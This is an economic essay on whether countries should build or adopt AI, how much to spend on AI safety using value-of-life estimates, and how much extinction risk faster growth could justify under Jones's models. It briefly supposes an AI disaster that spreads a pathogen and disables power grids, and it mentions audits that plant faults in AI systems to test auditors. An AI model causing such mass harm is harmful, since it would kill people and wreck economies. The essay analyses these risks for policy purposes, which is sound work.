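An example separates the loss from not building AI from the loss from not using it. Three countries each start with an output of 100 and grow at 2% a year. The first builds AI, and its growth rises to 4% immediately. The second uses AI that others have built and makes the same jump two years later. The third does neither. After ten years, the builder's output is 100 × 1.04^10 = 148, the user's is 100 × 1.02² × 1.04^8 = 142, and the non-user's is 122.

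The builder ends up 26 points ahead of the non-user, and the user gets about 20 of those points without building. The remaining 6 points are the loss from not building. The builder is 4% ahead of the user, and that gap stays the same as long as the delay stays at two years, while the non-user falls further behind every year. After twenty years, the builder has 219, the user 211 and the non-user 149.

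The result depends on how much AI adds to growth. The table shows the result for four rates, each with a two-year delay for the user.

| Growth with AI | Builder after ten years | User | Non-user | Builder's lead over user | User's lead over non-user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.07% (Acemoglu) | 122.7 | 122.5 | 121.9 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 2.7% (Aghion and Bunel) | 131 | 129 | 122 | 1.4% | 5.6% |
| 4% | 148 | 142 | 122 | 4.0% | 17% |
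| 10% | 259 | 223 | 122 | 16% | 83% |

At every growth rate, a country loses several times as much by not using AI as by not building it. But the loss from not building also rises with the growth rate, and at 10% a two-year delay leaves a country that only uses AI with 14% less output than one that builds it. So someone who expects explosive growth has a much better reason to want a national AI industry than someone who agrees with Acemoglu, though also more reason to worry about catastrophe.

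The length of the delay also matters. With growth at 4% and a delay of five years instead of two, the user reaches only 134, but still gets nearly half of the gain.

The example leaves out several benefits to the country that builds AI. Its AI companies earn profits abroad, pay taxes at home, and attract researchers who go on to start other firms. The World Bank describes a similar cycle in the San Francisco Bay Area, where skilled people attract investment, which attracts more skilled people.

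It also leaves out the cost of building. The $750 billion that the big US companies planned to spend in 2026 equals more than 2% of US GDP. A country with an economy a tenth the size would have to spend over 20% of its GDP to match them. It could instead train a model that is good but not the best, but its firms would then need a reason to use that model over a better foreign one.

### What inventors have kept

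The example understates the builder's advantage by an amount that depends mainly on what users pay. In 2004 William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept about 2% of the value of new technology since 1948. Competitors copied them, prices fell, and nearly all the benefit went to customers.

In the three-country example, the user produces 20 points more than the non-user in year ten. If foreign suppliers take 2% of that gain, the user pays them only 0.4 points. If they take half, it pays the builders 10 points and is left with 132. The case for having a national supplier would be much stronger at that price.

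Nordhaus's figure averages half a century of American business, so it may not hold for AI, which a few companies dominate. According to a separate World Bank document, the producers and owners of digital technologies capture most of the gains because of network effects and the advantages of scale. It advises countries with more developed digital economies to try to become producers. The evidence so far is mixed. The price of using advanced language models has fallen considerably, as one would expect from competition, but suppliers are still spending heavily to win customers, and prices could rise if only one or two remain.

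History also suggests that the benefit a country gets from a technology depends on how intensively it uses it, as well as on having access to it. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how technologies spread across countries over two centuries and found that new technologies now reach poor countries much sooner after rich ones than they used to, but that the gap in how intensively countries use them has widened. The slow arrival of technologies explains much of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, and the gap in intensity explains much of it in the twentieth.

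AI appears to be following the same pattern, only faster. Steam engines took about 80 years to spread from rich countries to poorer ones, electricity 40, and computers and the internet 20. ChatGPT took months, and half a year after its launch, middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic. Yet by April 2025 nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted it, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. The World Bank calculates this as a 36-fold gap, although the share of jobs that AI could affect is only three times as high in rich countries as in poor ones.

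The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about national power. He studied three industrial revolutions and concluded that the winner was usually the country that spread a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy. Many other accounts of the rise of great powers credit the country that dominated the most important new industry. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and used machinery across many industries. Japan led in electronics in the 1980s but did not become the leading economic power, as many Americans had feared it would.

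Ding's cases are good evidence against treating the invention of AI as the whole contest, but weaker evidence about a very fast transition. Diffusion decided those contests over several decades, and there may not be time for it to do so again if the six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues is anywhere near right.

### The advice to poorer countries

The World Bank advises poorer countries to adopt existing AI tools, then adapt them to local conditions, and later, in a few countries, advance the AI frontier. Its economists consider the last step unrealistic for most of these countries in the near future.

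The second step is included because imported tools often fail. A British model for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients did much worse on data from Vietnam, where the patients were different. A tool that screens diabetics for eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the photographs that nurses took, because the clinics had the wrong lighting. Local firms can fix problems like these without training a model from scratch, and many do. Among about 3,600 AI start-ups in developing countries, 84% adapt existing technology for businesses or consumers, while fewer than 1% work on foundation models or other advances in the technology.

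Poorer countries have less to gain from AI in the short run because fewer of their people do office work, but a smaller share of their jobs is also at risk of automation. The World Bank estimates that share at 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in rich ones. The shares of jobs in which AI could make workers more productive are much closer, at 16.2% and 18.7%.

Delay still has an economic cost. In a World Bank model of Poland's economy, the country can't recover the gains it loses by adopting AI late. The Bank also expects the gap in AI use between rich and poorer countries to widen from 24 to 46 percentage points by 2035 if AI spreads the way new technologies usually do.

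The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, reached a similar position in November. In *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, Grigorian (2026) argues that governments with high debts have little room for expensive AI industrial policies, and often fail to measure the full cost of these policies. They can afford better governance and conditions in which businesses use AI productively.

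Using AI without building it is good advice up to a point, but it is hard for countries that lack the infrastructure and skills. The International Monetary Fund scores countries' preparedness for AI on infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Advanced economies average 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32, according to Vota (2026), in *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready*. In sub-Saharan Africa, about a third of rural schools lack regular electricity. AI can also do harm where people don't know how to judge its advice. When small business owners in Kenya got an AI adviser, those who were already doing well improved, but those who were struggling did worse, partly because they followed generic advice that did not suit their business.

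None of this supports hurrying to build frontier AI. For most countries, the risk of falling behind comes from failing to adopt AI rather than failing to develop it. A government in a low-income country that wants the economic gains would do better to spend its next dollar on electricity, schooling or translating data into local languages than on training a model.

### The case for building anyway

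The three-country example may understate the user country's difficulties, most obviously because a supplier can cut it off. *Geopolitical realignment and the Global South AI divide* (2026), an opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, calls software without control of the hardware a "classic dependency trap". Only 32 countries host advanced data centers, and Latin America and Africa together have less than 3% of the world's computing capacity.

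Governments already restrict access to parts of the technology, as the United States does by limiting China's supply of advanced chips, and companies sometimes hold back models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software flaws by itself, only to selected partners. Anthropic had a good safety reason, and in June it put a model of the same class on general sale with extra safeguards. But for two months, companies and governments in other countries depended on a foreign company to decide whether they could use the model to repair their software.

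To estimate this risk roughly, suppose the user in the example loses access after year five and its growth falls back to 2%. Its output reaches 129 after ten years instead of 142. If the chance of that is one in ten, the expected loss is about 1.3 points of output in year ten. That would justify spending something on protection, but far less than it costs to compete at the frontier. Suddenly losing systems that hospitals and banks rely on would be worse, because output could fall rather than just grow more slowly.

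The example leaves out military power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on the competition between the United States and China, argues that a government could field a new capability, such as better targeting or control of drone swarms, within weeks of its appearing in a model. The company fears that an authoritarian government with the best AI could repress its own citizens more thoroughly and gain an advantage over democracies. A country might reasonably give up some income to prevent that. But this argument is different from the economic one, and a government that relies on it should say so, because a gain in military power for one country is usually a loss for another.

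The most serious objection to the example is that the two-year delay might grow. Anthropic argues that leads compound. A company with more computing power can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and as AI does more of the research, a better model helps to build the next one. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60% chance that fully automated AI research would produce more than three years of progress, at the current pace, in a single year. In that case, a country one year behind would be more than three years behind in capability. The gap might close once software approached computational limits, but a lot could happen before then.

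Anthropic has an interest here, since the chip controls it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors. It also concedes two points that limit its argument. The essay names China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories pursuing frontier AI, so the prospect of a decisive lead is a reason to build for at most two countries. For South Korea or France, building probably means having a weaker model under national control. Anthropic also accepts that a country slightly behind the frontier could come out ahead if it adopted AI faster and more widely, which is close to Ding's view.

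Downloadable models are the main evidence for a lower estimate. Developers in several countries, including China, France, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, publish models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can copy and run. A supplier cannot take back a model it has released, and can't charge much for it when free alternatives exist. The delay may also be shorter than two years. In May, Anthropic estimated that the best American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and Chinese companies had released many of their models for download.

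This gives a country cheaper insurance than building frontier models. It can keep copies of good open models, own enough chips to run them for essential services, and design its systems to work with several suppliers, as the World Bank recommends. If a foreign company then withdrew its service, the country could switch to a model that was perhaps a year old. It would still need power and chips, and export controls can restrict its supply of chips.

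The insurance that open models provide may also get worse. The share of notable new models that developers release openly has fallen steadily since 2020, by the World Bank's count, and Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to withhold their best models. If that continues, the user in the example will fall further behind the builder or pay more to keep up. The openness that protects users also makes models less safe, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

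## Putting a value on lives at risk and setting a safety budget

A government that wants the gains from AI can pay to make the technology safer instead of giving it up. To decide how much to pay, it needs a price for reducing people's risk of death, usually the value of a statistical life.

### Where the $10 million comes from

Economists infer the value of a life from choices in which people trade money against small risks of death, since survival has no market price. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that US agencies rely mainly on wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one pays $1,000 more a year and carries an extra 1-in-10,000 annual chance of death. Each year, 10,000 workers in the riskier job together earn an extra $10 million, and on average one of them dies from the added risk, which implies a value of $10 million per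 life.

Purchases of bicycle helmets, smoke alarms and airbags also show what people will pay to reduce a risk. European agencies tend to ask people in surveys what they would pay.

Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, write the value as a formula. For a person with wealth w and a probability p of dying, it is

[u(w) − b(w)] / [(1 − p) u′(w) + p b′(w)],

where u(w) is the utility of being alive with that wealth and b(w) is the utility of leaving it to others. The numerator is what the person loses by dying. The denominator is what one more dollar is worth, averaged over living and dying, and dividing by it turns the loss into money.

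Estimates of the value of a statistical life in the studies that Martin and Pindyck collect range from $3–4 million, based on soldiers' decisions to re-enlist, to $9–13 million, based on married couples' decisions about jobs. The US Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), up from $9.1 million for 2012, because it adjusts the value for prices and incomes. So the $10 million that Jones uses is on the low side for current US policy.

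At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person. This is more than a year of US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person.

### Choosing between consumption and safety

Jones builds his 2025 paper on safety spending around this calculation. He assumes that somebody will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it less dangerous. A typical person divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of a period of T years there is a single chance of extinction, δ(x), which is smaller if x is larger. The person maximizes

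u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V, where c + x = y.

V is the utility of the rest of the person's life after the danger has passed, and β discounts it because it comes later. Future generations count for nothing in the basic version. At the best choice, the last dollar does equal good in either use:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) β V.

The left side is the utility from consuming one more dollar. The right side is how much that dollar would reduce the risk, multiplied by the value of the life it would protect. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives x/c on the left. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, x/c equals s/(1 − s), and the condition becomes

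s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years, measured in years of current consumption. Jones divides $10 million by consumption of $56,000 per person, a higher figure than in his earlier work, and gets about 180. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, which he considers low, the right side is

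0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

So spending about 1.8% of income on safety could be worthwhile. At an effectiveness of 0.01, 10% more spending would lower a 1% risk only to 0.999%.

For the full results Jones has to assume how the risk responds to larger sums. In his baseline, half of the 1% risk is beyond the reach of any spending, and each year's worth of GDP that society spends halves what remains of the other half. After k years' worth of GDP, the risk is

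δ = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^k.

The first year's worth lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and the second lowers it to 0.625%. With γ = 2 and a danger ten years away, Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The table shows how his answer changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
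|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk, instead of half | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, instead of half | 7.2 |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger is twenty years away | 10.2 |
| Future people count as much as one more present-day population | 29.5 |

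He also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2% and varying the other inputs widely. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33% of them, because even the first dollar is worth more as consumption when the risk is very low, when little of it is removable, or when money does little to remove it. Assuming a baseline risk of 0.1% is enough to make the best amount zero.

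### A problem with the large figures

These percentages are too high for the value of life Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Even removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $100,000.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures safety spending against ten years of income but sets the value of life at 180 times one year of income, so life counts for ten times too much relative to the spending. With the same unit for both, optimal safety spending in the baseline is zero. Spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and reduce the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000. Even the first dollars spent would each buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The simulations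 have the same mismatch, so their average is also too high. The rough figure of 1.8% still holds as a share of one year's income, or a single payment of about $1,000 per person.

The zero depends on the curve that Jones assumed, so it does not rule out a large safety budget. A simpler test, which needs no curve, is to calculate how far a budget would have to lower the risk to be worth its cost, at $10 million per life and without counting future generations.

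| Share of GDP spent each year for ten years | Cost per person | Reduction in risk that would justify it | As a share of a 1% risk | As a share of a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third of 1% | $2,800 | 0.028 points | 2.8% | 0.28% |
| 1% | $8,500 | 0.085 points | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| 5% | $42,500 | 0.43 points | 43% | 4.3% |
| 15.8% | $134,000 | 1.34 points | more than all of it | 13% |

The first row is about $100 billion a year for the United States, which Jones called "straightforward to justify" in an August 2025 presentation. If the total danger is 1%, that budget needs to remove about a thirty-fifth of it, which seems reasonable to hope for. A budget of 5% of GDP would have to remove nearly half, and I would want strong evidence before believing that it could.

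### The Covid comparison

Jones supports his case with the example of the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and lost nearly 4% of GDP as people and governments cut back economic activity to avoid deaths. If the danger from AI is at least that large, he argues, a similar sacrifice could make sense.

The example shows that a rich country will accept a large economic loss when many lives are at stake, but it is weaker evidence of how large a loss the country should accept. Jones says there is little reason to think that 4% was optimal. Early in the pandemic, he and two colleagues had estimated that Americans would give up as much as 28% of a year's GDP to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44%. The 0.3% also covers only the deaths that happened despite the precautions. The lost output should instead be compared with the deaths the precautions prevented, and that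 number is uncertain.

People also knew that staying at home reduced contact with infected people, and those who stayed at home got much of the protection themselves. The economist Judith Chevalier makes the point about who is protected in a response to Jones. Chevalier (2025) notes in *Existential AI risk* that a country that reduces the risk of extinction from AI protects everyone else too, so its past spending on its own citizens may be a poor guide. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, suggests climate change as another comparison. He puts US spending on preventing it at 0.6 to 1.2% of GDP, though its trends are easier to predict than AI's.

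### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis and current spending

Shulman and Thornley arrive at large sums using a more conventional method. They expect a package of US government measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

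By their definition, a global catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people out of a population of under 9 billion. Each American's chance of dying in one is therefore at least five in nine, and the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package's benefits exceed its cost even if future generations are given no weight.

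Nearly every input in that calculation is conservative. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The estimated reduction in risk is the argument's weak point because it is a judgment. They defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their $400 billion is about 1.3% of a year's US GDP. On Jones's baseline curve, spending that much would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points, so they assume the money is more than twenty times as effective as he does.

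AI also accounts for very little of the package. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for pandemic defenses, which have a separate justification. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics happen often enough to support such a calculation, but AI has no comparable record of disasters.

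Current spending on AI safety is far below any of the budgets in the table. The estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of philanthropic funders, add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. More than half of the 2026 total comes from one organization, Coefficient Giving. The figures are partly guesswork, may count some grants twice, and leave out what governments and AI companies spend. The consultancy McKinsey expects investment in AI infrastructure and models to reach about $769 billion in 2026 (The Tribune, *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to USD 769 bn in 2026*, 2026), which is over 400 times the safety estimate for that year.

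"The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," Jones told Gilson (2026) in an interview for Stanford's business school. His conclusion holds despite the problem with his units. Suppose Americans alone paid $1.8 billion a year for ten years. The total of about $53 each would be worth paying if it lowered their risk of death by 0.0005 percentage points, which is 1/1,900 of a 1% risk.

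### Disasters that leave survivors

Martin and Pindyck provide a way to value disasters short of extinction, which Jones's model leaves out, by putting lost lives and lost consumption on one scale. They take the value of a statistical life to be about seven times lifetime consumption and find the fall in a living person's consumption that would be as bad as death. With γ = 2, it is a fall of seven-eighths. They then ask what fall in *everyone's* consumption would be as bad as a disaster that kills a fraction f of the population and leaves the survivors as rich as before. Again with γ = 2, the answer is

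1 − 1/(1 + 7f).

If 5% of people die, roughly the toll of the 1918 influenza in Europe and the United States, the loss is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption. If 10% die, the loss is equivalent to a 41% fall. GDP statistics would not reflect most of this loss. The 1918 influenza, for example, had little effect on output per person.

An AI disaster might well both kill people and damage the economy, for example by spreading a pathogen and disabling power grids. Suppose it kills 5% of people and permanently cuts the survivors' consumption by 20%. The deaths are as bad as cutting everyone's consumption to 74% of its former level, and the economic damage reduces that by a further 20%, to 59%. Together, the losses are as bad as a 41% fall in everyone's consumption.

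Martin and Pindyck also estimate that people would give up about 10% of their consumption every year, permanently, to avoid pandemics that arrive about once in fifty years and kill 4% of the population on average. Roughly 40% of that amount is due to the separate threat of deep recessions, because losses hurt more when people may already have become poorer. The dangers interact, so a government can't set a budget for each one separately and add them up. In this model, people would pay less to remove both threats together than the sum of what they would pay to remove each alone.

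### From tiny risks to large ones

The evidence for the $10 million value per life comes from risks of around 1 in 10,000. A 1% chance of extinction is a hundred times larger, and some estimates for AI are 10%. Multiplying $10 million by the risk assumes that people would pay as much to avoid each additional percentage point of risk as they would to avoid the first. That cannot be right for large risks, because people would run out of money.

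Multiplying a large risk of death by the value of life overstates how much consumption a person would give up to remove it. In the utility function from the earlier sections, with γ = 2 and a year of life worth six years of consumption, u(c) = 7 − 1/c, where current consumption is set to 1. Someone facing a 10% risk of death has an expected welfare of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Permanently giving up 37.5% of consumption to remove the risk would leave them with the same welfare, since 7 − 1/0.625 = 5.4. Multiplying the risk by the value of life gives 10% × 6, or 60%.

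| Risk of death removed | Share of consumption worth giving up, by simple multiplication | By the utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 300% | 75% |
| 100% | 600% | 86% |

Simple multiplication is therefore accurate enough for a 1% risk, badly wrong at 10% and meaningless beyond that. Martin and Pindyck cite a study that used data on the same group of about 8,000 people to estimate what they would pay to reduce a small risk of death and what they would pay to avoid certain death. The first estimate implied a value of a statistical life of $8.4 million, while the second was only $447,000. Multiplying the US population by the usual value of a statistical life gives about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's GDP over the next forty years.

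The sum people would demand to accept a danger can be much higher than the sum they would pay to avoid it, because income limits only what they can pay. If an AI company creates a risk that others never agreed to, the sum they would demand may be the fairer measure.

Actual spending on extinction risks suggests a lower value. Chevalier estimates that US programs to find and deflect asteroids cost at most $3 billion and reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by about 1 in 83,000, which saves roughly 4,000 lives on average. The cost per life is about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a danger ten years away. Chevalier suggests that people may consider extinction less bad than the same number of separate deaths, or may find tiny probabilities hard to judge.

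Her calculation assumes that more money would have bought more protection at the same price. If the best asteroid defenses were cheap, we can infer little from the low cost per life about how much the government would have paid to save one. The example is better evidence about politics, since the program went largely unfunded for a decade after Congress ordered the search in 2005, even though most Americans support asteroid defense.

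More basically, nobody has measured how much risk safety spending removes. Researchers cannot compare worlds that funded AI safety with worlds that did not, the way car makers can compare deaths with and without airbags. Newer models also lack this measurement. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes a relationship between safety research and danger and then varies it. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked how much risk a dollar removes, and pointed out that people in the field often accuse one another of making the danger worse.

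It is unclear what counts as safety spending because, as Lashkari observes, most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how AI develops. A rule that delays a model's release for testing may cost little in salaries but a great deal in lost output, and the safety budget should include both. Lashkari also notes that all AI investment came to about 1% of US GDP when he wrote, so a safety budget of 8% would have been eight times that investment. Funders spending on that scale would soon run out of good projects and trained researchers.

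The first few billion dollars are much easier to defend, because they can go to the most promising work and need to remove only a tiny share of the risk to be worth spending. Some could also fund tests of which safety methods work, such as planting faults in AI systems and checking whether auditors find them. The results would give a government some basis for deciding whether to spend the next hundred billion, though they would not reveal the probability of extinction.

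## Calculating the highest risk that faster growth could justify

Some danger will probably remain however much a government spends on safety. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much danger people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In one of his two models, society chooses how many years to run a dangerous AI, and in the other it decides once whether to build the AI.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

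Suppose that consumption per person grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and that humanity faces a hazard of δ a year. Society picks the number of years, T, and then switches the AI off. Consumption stays at its new level forever. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive immediately. With today's consumption set to 1, consumption after T years of AI is e^(gT) and the chance of survival is e^(−δT), so expected welfare is proportional to

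e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT)).

The discount rate and the size of the population multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the best choice of T.

One more year of AI costs δ × u(c), the chance of extinction times the utility that extinction would destroy. It adds g × c × u′(c), because consumption rises by the fraction g and each extra unit is worth u′(c). Society should keep going while the benefit exceeds the cost, and stop when they are equal. Dividing both by δ × c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule:

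v(c) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, which is 6 for an average American today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from each extra dollar. Society therefore runs the AI until life is too valuable to keep risking.

Jones sets g at 10% and δ at 1% a year, so society stops when v reaches 10. With γ = 1, v(c) is 6 + log c, so consumption has to rise 55-fold (log c = 4). That takes 40 years at 10% growth and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. With γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% above today's. That takes 4.5 years and carries a risk of about 4%. With γ = 3, society stops after 2.4 years.

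A 55-fold gain is enormous. By comparison, US output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, and American living standards are around 50 times those of the least developed countries. Even so, a one-in-three chance of extinction is a startling risk to accept for it.

If the hazard is 2% a year, g/δ falls to 5. This is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ. The table adds two hazard rates to Jones's.

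| Yearly hazard | Years of AI, γ = 1 | Total risk, γ = 1 | Years of AI, γ = 2 | Total risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 9.5% | 0.9 | 1.4% |
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

With logarithmic utility, the recommended period of AI use falls from 40 years to none as the hazard rises from 1% to 1.7%. Nobody can estimate the hazard that precisely, so a government could not use the rule to set a date for stopping AI.

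The 33% figure is also a weaker case for speed than it looks. Expected welfare after 40 years of AI is 0.67 × 10 = 6.7, only 12% higher than today's 6. Stopping after 20 years would give 0.82 × 8 = 6.55, nearly four-fifths of the improvement, with a total risk of 18%. The second 20 years add 15 percentage points of extinction risk and raise expected welfare by only 0.15.

### Whether to build it at all

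Jones's other model is closer to the choice that governments argue about. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year forever. With AI it grows at 10%, but there is a single chance of extinction at the moment of adoption. Setting expected welfare with AI, (1 − δ) × U(AI), equal to U(no AI) gives the break-even risk:

δ* = 1 − U(no AI) / U(AI),

where U is the discounted welfare of everyone alive, added up over all future years. For γ above 1 and starting consumption of 1,

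U = ū/r − 1 / [(γ − 1)(r + (γ − 1)g)].

Here r is the effective discount rate, which equals the ordinary discount rate minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Deaths raise r because fewer people remain to enjoy the future, and births lower it. Jones sets the ordinary rate minus the birth rate at 1% and the death rate at 1%, so r is 2%.

When γ = 2, utility in any year is 7 − 1/c. A constant 7 a year, discounted at 2%, is worth 7/0.02 = 350. The subtracted term, 1/c, shrinks at the growth rate g, so its discounted value is 1/(0.02 + g).

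- Without AI: 350 − 1/0.04 = 325.
- With AI: 350 − 1/0.12 = 341.7.
- Break-even risk: 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

Jones calculates the break-even risk for three values of γ and four kinds of AI. Two of the four kinds also halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. Two cause a *singularity*, which here means that consumption immediately becomes infinite.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
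|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

### Why infinite wealth is worth so little risk

With γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the break-even risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Jones derives a formula for the infinite case:

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r),

where g₀ is growth without AI. For γ = 2 this is 1/(1 + 6) × 1/(1 + 1) = 1/14, or 7.1%.

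The first factor, one-seventh, comes from the ceiling on utility. An average American already has a utility of 6 a year, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Losing a year of existing life therefore takes away six times as much utility as infinite wealth would add to that year. The second factor, one-half, arises because people would become rich anyway, only more slowly. If consumption stayed at today's level forever, welfare would be 300. Ordinary growth of 2% would raise it to 325, and infinite consumption would raise it to 350, so ordinary growth delivers half of the possible gain without any danger from AI.

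With γ at 1 or below, utility has no upper bound, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer values above 1. Someone who favors faster AI development could fairly object that disliking a conclusion is weak evidence about how people value money. But the conclusion is very hard to accept, because it would mean taking a 99% chance of killing everyone in exchange for a 1% chance of infinite consumption.

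The ceiling is also more questionable than the formula suggests. Its value is based on what people pay today to avoid small risks of death, and they can only spend their money on things that exist today. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension*, a forum post on Jones's paper, credits the economist Philip Trammell with the point that a person with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine or electronics. New products may therefore raise the ceiling. If products made possible by AI raised it from 7 to 8, the break-even risk with 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 17%. This is one of the better arguments for speed, but ordinary progress also brings new products, so only the additional increase from AI counts in its favor.

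### Why longer lives are different

Halving the death rate raises the break-even risk far more than infinite wealth does. With γ = 2, r falls from 2% to 1.5%, and welfare with AI becomes 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458. The break-even risk is then 1 − 325/458, or 29%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the lower death rate, since the break-even risk would still be 26% if AI halved the death rate without raising growth.

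Extra consumption makes each year better only up to a limit, while longer life adds years that are each worth about as much as the one before. Jones describes extinction risk and lower mortality as "in the same units" because both change people's chances of being alive. A patient who would refuse a dangerous operation to become rich might sensibly accept it to cure a fatal disease.

Jones assumes the death rate halves immediately, which no technology could achieve. If it halved only after 20 years, the break-even risk for γ = 2 would still be about 23%.

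A bigger uncertainty is whether the cures require the dangerous kind of AI. If narrower medical systems could deliver most of them, the "no AI" welfare should include those cures too, and they would no longer justify much risk. The size of the assumed benefit is another weak point, because doubling the human lifespan would take much more than curing cancer and heart disease. People with those diseases usually have others, and they would still age.

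Part of the 29% also comes from counting additional people. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean a larger population, and his measure adds up everyone's welfare. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) varies this part of the model. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk is 52%. If each additional person adds less welfare as the population grows, the acceptable risk can fall to 8%. The right figure depends on whose lives count and how heavily to discount the future.

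### Rich and poor

These figures are for an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year. Under Jones's formula, poorer people should accept more risk. The table shows how much more at different starting incomes, if growth rises from 2% to 10% and mortality doesn't change.

| Consumption per year | Break-even risk, γ = 1 | Break-even risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $13,000 | 40% | 15% |
| $20,000 | 39% | 10% |
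| $40,000 | 36% | 4.9% |
| $80,000 | 34% | 2.4% |

With γ = 2, the person on $13,000 would rationally accept over six times as much risk as the person on $80,000, because the richer person's utility is already close to its upper limit. With γ = 1, income makes little difference, because doubling consumption adds the same utility at any income.

If the risk is 10% and γ is 2, a rich country deciding for its own citizens should refuse to build. That refusal would also deny people living on $13,000 a gamble they have good reason to want. Rich countries could compensate them with transfers that permanently raise their consumption by 30%, which would be worth as much to them as the gamble. The transfers would be expensive, but a rich country that imposes its caution on everyone and offers nothing in return treats poorer people's interests as less important than its own.

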